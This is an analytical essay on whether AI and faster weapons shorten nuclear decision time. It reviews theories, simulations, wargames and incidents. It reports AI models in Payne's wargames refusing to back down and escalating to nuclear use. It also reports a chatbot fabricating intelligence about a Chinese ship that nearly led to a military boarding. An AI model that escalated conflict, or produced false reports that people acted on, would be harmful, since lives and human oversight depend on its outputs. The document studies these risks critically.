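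Perimeter supports only part of Horowitz's argument. It suggests that fear of a sudden attack can lead a state to hand over launch authority. But Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them, and fast conventional warfare had little to do with it. The system may even have eased the pressure on them, since a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. In return, the Soviet Union accepted a greater risk of error further down the chain of command.

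Kroenig and Massa point out that a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes, which they consider too little time for a state to identify it, decide and launch. A leader who knows this gains nothing by hurrying. Very short warning may therefore remove the option of launching first instead of making it more tempting, unless the state has automated its response or delegated authority. Kroenig and Massa say that no nuclear-armed state plans to do either and that governments have good reasons not to.

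Horowitz (2026) gives similar weight to reasons for doubt. Armed forces want their weapons to work and to stay under their control, especially nuclear ones. Their war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Faster detection could also save time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had already written in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that autonomous systems could both save time and cause unintended escalation. Horowitz (2026) adds an account of when each effect is more likely.

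AI's effect on a crisis depends partly on how well people's trust in a system matches its quality. Horowitz describes an early period of overconfidence, when users overlook a new system's errors. A "trust gap" follows, when the technology has improved but people still doubt it, so a warning officer might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Real technologies need not follow this sequence, as Horowitz acknowledges, and an accident could set adoption back.

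The other part of the theory is a state's confidence in its second-strike capability. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States would. Russia is harder to explain, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but has also worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia seeing itself as weaker in conventional forces and so relying more on nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, but a state's confidence is hard to observe from outside. Analysts who infer a lack of confidence from a state's interest in automation can't then use that same interest as evidence for the theory.

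Horowitz also distinguishes AI from hypersonic weapons. Both may make war seem faster and push states towards less stable launch postures, but only AI also tempts people to defer to a machine's judgment. A hypersonic glider can leave an officer less time to check a warning without making the check seem unnecessary. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid had failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

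### Automation to make threats believable

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state might automate nuclear launch even if it had plenty of time. When two states can destroy each other, each has reason to doubt the other's nuclear threats, because carrying them out would be suicidal. A threat is easier to believe if a computer will launch regardless of what the leader later wants. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but this kind of system could help an aggressor keep what it had taken.

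A survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A real government would find it harder to make such a threat credible, because it would need to convince its opponents that the automated system existed and that nobody would switch it off. If NATO intervened anyway, Russia would face a nuclear war it had hoped to avoid.

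The experiment therefore provides evidence of a motive, though not of any government acting on it. If a state did automate its nuclear forces, observers could not assume that it did so for fear of acting too late, because it might have had this other motive.

### Johnson's flash war

*AI and the bomb* (Johnson, 2023) opens with a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, set in June 2025. In less than two hours it turns nuclear and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain what happened. Stratheia's *Book Review* describes a scenario in which both countries have put AI into nuclear command and control and trusted it to make fully autonomous decisions. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) draws a broader lesson, that AI in neighbouring systems could combine in unforeseen ways even if it never controlled nuclear weapons. This argument is harder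 to dismiss, because the two countries' pledges to keep AI out of the key nuclear decisions do not cover everything around those decisions.

In Johnson's account, faster systems leave less time for decisions and fewer chances to calm a crisis. AI also disrupts the "escalation ladder", the Cold War image of conflict rising in recognisable steps, by creating shortcuts between them. One side may think it has taken a small step while the other sees a large one, and false information makes this worse. Johnson also warns of catalytic war, in which a third country or a non-state group uses AI to provoke nuclear powers into fighting each other.

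The University of Aberdeen's announcement *Dr James Johnson publishes new book AI and the Bomb* describes a framework that draws on political psychology and neuroscience as well as strategy. Johnson's approach conflicts with that of Kroenig and Massa, who assume that a leader will compare the disadvantages of each option. Johnson argues that this picture of rational deterrence is becoming untenable in an age of AI and misinformation. Kroenig and Massa answer that an irrational leader might launch for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday". This answers a vague appeal to irrationality, but it works less well against automation bias, a specific and predictable error.

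Hypersonic weapons feature more clearly in Johnson's earlier book, *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare*, which pairs them with drone swarms in a chapter called "Fast and the furious".

Arms Control Today's reviewer called *AI and the Bomb* the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years. The reviewer also pointed out that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space technology, GPS and 3D printing. The reviewer treated this as common practice among writers on the subject, but such a broad definition makes the theory difficult to test. A crisis that began with a jammed navigation signal could count as evidence for the dangers of AI, even if no AI system had made a mistake.

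## Simulations, wargames and real incidents

Nuclear powers have never fought the kind of large, fast war these theories describe, so researchers study how people, and more recently AI models, act in simulated crises. A few real incidents also show how dangerous errors begin and how people catch them.

### A president with a missile warning

The simulation that most closely imitates a president's launch decision is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality exercise named after the card that carries the launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, designed it after interviewing former officials. From September to December 2021 they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The study consisted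 of one experiment and two controlled observations.

Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes playing the president in a simulation of a nuclear crisis. A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military aide leads the president to the Situation Room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, most likely aimed at the American missile silos, and that about two million Americans will die. A Secret Service officer talks over this about evacuation by helicopter. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general points to a countdown clock and warns that the country will lose all its silo missiles if the president has not decided by zero. When Borger looked at the clock, it showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The aide then presents three strike plans. The smallest would kill five to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million.

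Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the alert and learned that nobody could be sure. He rejected all three plans and ordered retaliation only after the first missiles had landed. But Kütt told him that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three plans. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a 2026 interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds of participants launch, even among those warned that the alarm might be false.

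The scenario resembles a massive strike on the silos, the one case in which Chambers and colleagues expected strong pressure to launch. Even then, the American submarines at sea would survive, so a president could wait and still retaliate. Weiner thinks so few people waited because, in a crisis, they fall back on the language and habits they have learned and protect military assets ahead of lives. Weiner also thinks some participants chose a plan just to get the experience over with. In a seminar summary for the Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that a president is unlikely to meet even basic expectations of rational choice. That conclusion counts against Kroenig and Massa's argument, which assumes that a leader will compare the alternatives.

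But the participants were not presidents, and nobody would die if they chose badly. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped fund the project. The aides in the simulation push hard for a launch, and one asks how the president could face the country after failing to respond. Real advisers might push less, although General Butler remembered a system that put similar pressure on the president. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can check how participants explained themselves.

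The reported results are weak evidence about decision time, mainly because they do not compare a short deadline with a long one. People might launch just as often with an hour to think. Related survey research suggests that the list of options itself strongly affects what people choose. In an experiment reported in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025), Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" appeared on the list. Those who switched to it would otherwise have picked the plan with the fewest deaths. A president is always free to refuse, but many people apparently don't think of refusing unless someone offers it as an option.

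Paul Slovic, a psychologist, Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, and their colleagues found a similar effect when they asked people whether to use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save American troops. When respondents could choose between no strike, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, more of them chose the 100,000 option than when it was the only strike on offer, because it looked mild next to the larger one. No missiles were on their way to the United States in this scenario, so the effect can occur without time pressure. A short deadline could make it worse, because a hurried president has less chance to ask for a plan that nobody has prepared.

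### Wargames with autonomous weapons

Wargames are more relevant than the Nuclear Biscuit to the claim that AI speeds up conventional war, because they can show how two sides react to each other rather than how one person acts under pressure. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a game about a conventional crisis in which both AI and people made military decisions. Players could set how much freedom their autonomous systems had, and they used the settings as signals, showing resolve by giving the systems more freedom.

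The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. These findings suggest that a player who gives the machines more freedom as a warning to the other side also makes them more likely to act before anyone can respond to the warning.

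RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often this would happen. The game also did not involve nuclear weapons, so it supports Horowitz's argument only up to the point where leaders begin to lose control of a conventional war. It did not test what they would then do with their nuclear forces.

A larger set of games produced a different result. In early 2023 the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying the AI capabilities of the two sides had no observable effect on strategy. Players tended to combine diplomatic, economic and military measures whatever the level of AI.

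The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. The CSIS games tested how people plan when they are unsure how much AI a rival has. In the RAND game, autonomous systems acted during the crisis, and their speed caused the trouble. If both results hold up, machines acting faster than leaders can follow are a greater danger than leaders knowing that the enemy has AI. But the RAND game needs to be repeated with more players before anyone can rely heavily on its result.

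### AI models in the place of leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes wargames with no human players. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear superpowers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither side saw the other's choice until it had made its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

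Nine games had no deadline and 12 had one. The counts below were calculated from Payne's percentages and head-to-head totals, and exclude three games in which a model played against itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 looked passive in open-ended games, but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it would otherwise lose at a deadline. Against Claude, it lost three open-ended games and won three with deadlines.

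These results do not prove that time pressure makes AI more dangerous, because the deadlines were set in turns, between 12 and 20, rather than minutes. A model facing a deadline could reason for as long on each move as a model without one. The deadline instead made waiting riskier, since a side that was behind would lose at a known point unless it did something drastic first. That resembles the position of a leader who expects to lose a conventional war within days more than that of a leader with six minutes to judge a radar warning. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a contest over resources, so the stakes may have changed along with the time limit. Each cell of the table covers only four to eight games, so one or two different outcomes would change the percentages a lot.

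The models never accommodated the opponent or withdrew, even when they were losing badly. At most they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than they secured compliance. Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the simulations. League and Dawson's own games went differently, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) they set out to explain Payne's figure.

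League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players found ways to avoid war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals set by the game, not from the models' own tendencies. But they ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne gave players a menu, so they can't tell which difference between the studies mattered. The surveys on human decisions give some reason to think the menu contributed to escalation.

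Another feature of Payne's design pushed towards escalation. To imitate the confusion of war, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent did not know that this was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents never made an action milder and happened only after a game had reached the nuclear threshold.

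Even a flawless version of this experiment would not show what a government would do. A government consists of many people who argue, delay, leak and sometimes refuse, and who have families in the target area, while a model only produces text about a fictional country. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts given the same US-China crisis. Running a model a thousand times doesn't remove its biases, because every run shares them. Researchers also can't compare the results with real nuclear exchanges between two nuclear-armed states, since there have been none. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model may similarly repeat the Cold War strategy books in its training data.

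Payne's results are more relevant to the case Geist and Lohn describe, in which AI advises leaders. If a leader asks a model for advice, the model's tendencies become part of the decision, including any tendency to avoid recommending backing down. An experiment to test this would have people make decisions with the model's help under a real time limit.

### Petrov's five missiles

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

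In later interviews, Petrov said that the system first showed one missile and then four more, and that he made up his mind after about five minutes, with alarms sounding and a telephone in his hand. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Radar had picked up nothing, but real missiles from American silos would probably still have been below the horizon after five minutes. His best evidence was the small number of missiles, because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was still new. He then had to wait for most of the flight time to find out whether he was right.

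Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov's job was to assess the warning, not to order a launch. His superiors and the Soviet leadership could still have doubted the warning, but they would have had less time and would have started from his report that the attack was real.

Petrov's few minutes mattered because they let him compare the alarm with what he knew about war, which the system could not do. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether AI would have reached the same conclusion. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that data collected in peacetime may not resemble data from a crisis, which would make the AI hard to train. If a programmer gave the software Petrov's rule that small attacks are probably false alarms,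 an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by launching only five missiles at first.

The Oko incident is evidence that warning systems fail and that human judgment can catch the failure. But Oko did not use machine learning, and the feared attack was by ordinary ballistic missiles, so the incident does not support the claim that faster missiles or AI have made such failures more common.

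### The Chinese ship

The best-documented recent error involving AI occurred in intelligence analysis rather than early warning. In September 2026, CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Citing four people familiar with the episode, it reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the CNN account.

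An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board. Officials stopped the operation only after they rechecked the underlying intelligence. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

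The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. People are somewhat wary of a chatbot's answer, but a report in the usual format looks as if an analyst wrote and checked it. This goes beyond ordinary automation bias because later readers may not have known they were trusting a machine.

The incident supports the narrow point that AI can help turn a weak piece of intelligence into a military operation against a nuclear-armed state before anyone checks the source. It involved no missile warning or hypersonic weapon, and the published account gives no sign that the analyst had only minutes to work. There was still time for a second look, and someone stopped the boarding. After a missile warning, a similar second look would have to fit into three or four minutes.

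Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the incident to question how reassuring it is to keep a "human in the loop". Humans asked the question and passed on the report, and other humans sent the aircraft. But the incident also gives some support to human oversight, because humans caught the mistake when someone went back to the original evidence. CNN found that the American military has no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

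### Faster warning, human control

The Pentagon is now seeking AI for missile tracking as well. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The system would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Contractors must also show large improvements in accuracy, because existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that fly close together.

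The software would issue alerts with a confidence score. Under the request, an analyst could take part in handling the alerts, a human could supervise the process, or it could run automatically. The request also calls for direct links to other machines so that alerts can drive automated command systems.

A delay of a few seconds would be useful for missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which targets to use scarce interceptors on. It would help less with a nuclear warning than the figure suggests, because officers spend much of their time on an alert deciding whether to believe it. Better tracking could make that judgment easier. But if the software merged satellite and radar data into a single score, officers might no longer notice when the two conflicted. Intelligence reports are also inputs, so an error like the one about the Chinese ship could raise the score of a false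 alarm.

The request concerns missile defence and threats in space, not the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Governments have made several promises about that decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment together in July 2022. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House suggests extending this agreement to every nuclear-armed state.

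The 2022 American commitment is broader than the agreement between Biden and Xi because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch order. But an analyst who approves a machine's alert after a quick look might satisfy the commitment.

These pledges would prevent a machine from launching on its own, but they do not give anyone more time to decide. Missile flight, detection and briefing take just as long when a human makes the decision, and requiring human checks may even use up some of the available time.

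Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could lead to nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. All three dangers work through a human decision-maker, so a state could fully keep its pledge of human control and still face them. If AI doubles the number of reports that reach a president in ten minutes, the president has half as long to consider each one. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit had complete control over the launch decision, and about two-thirds launched.
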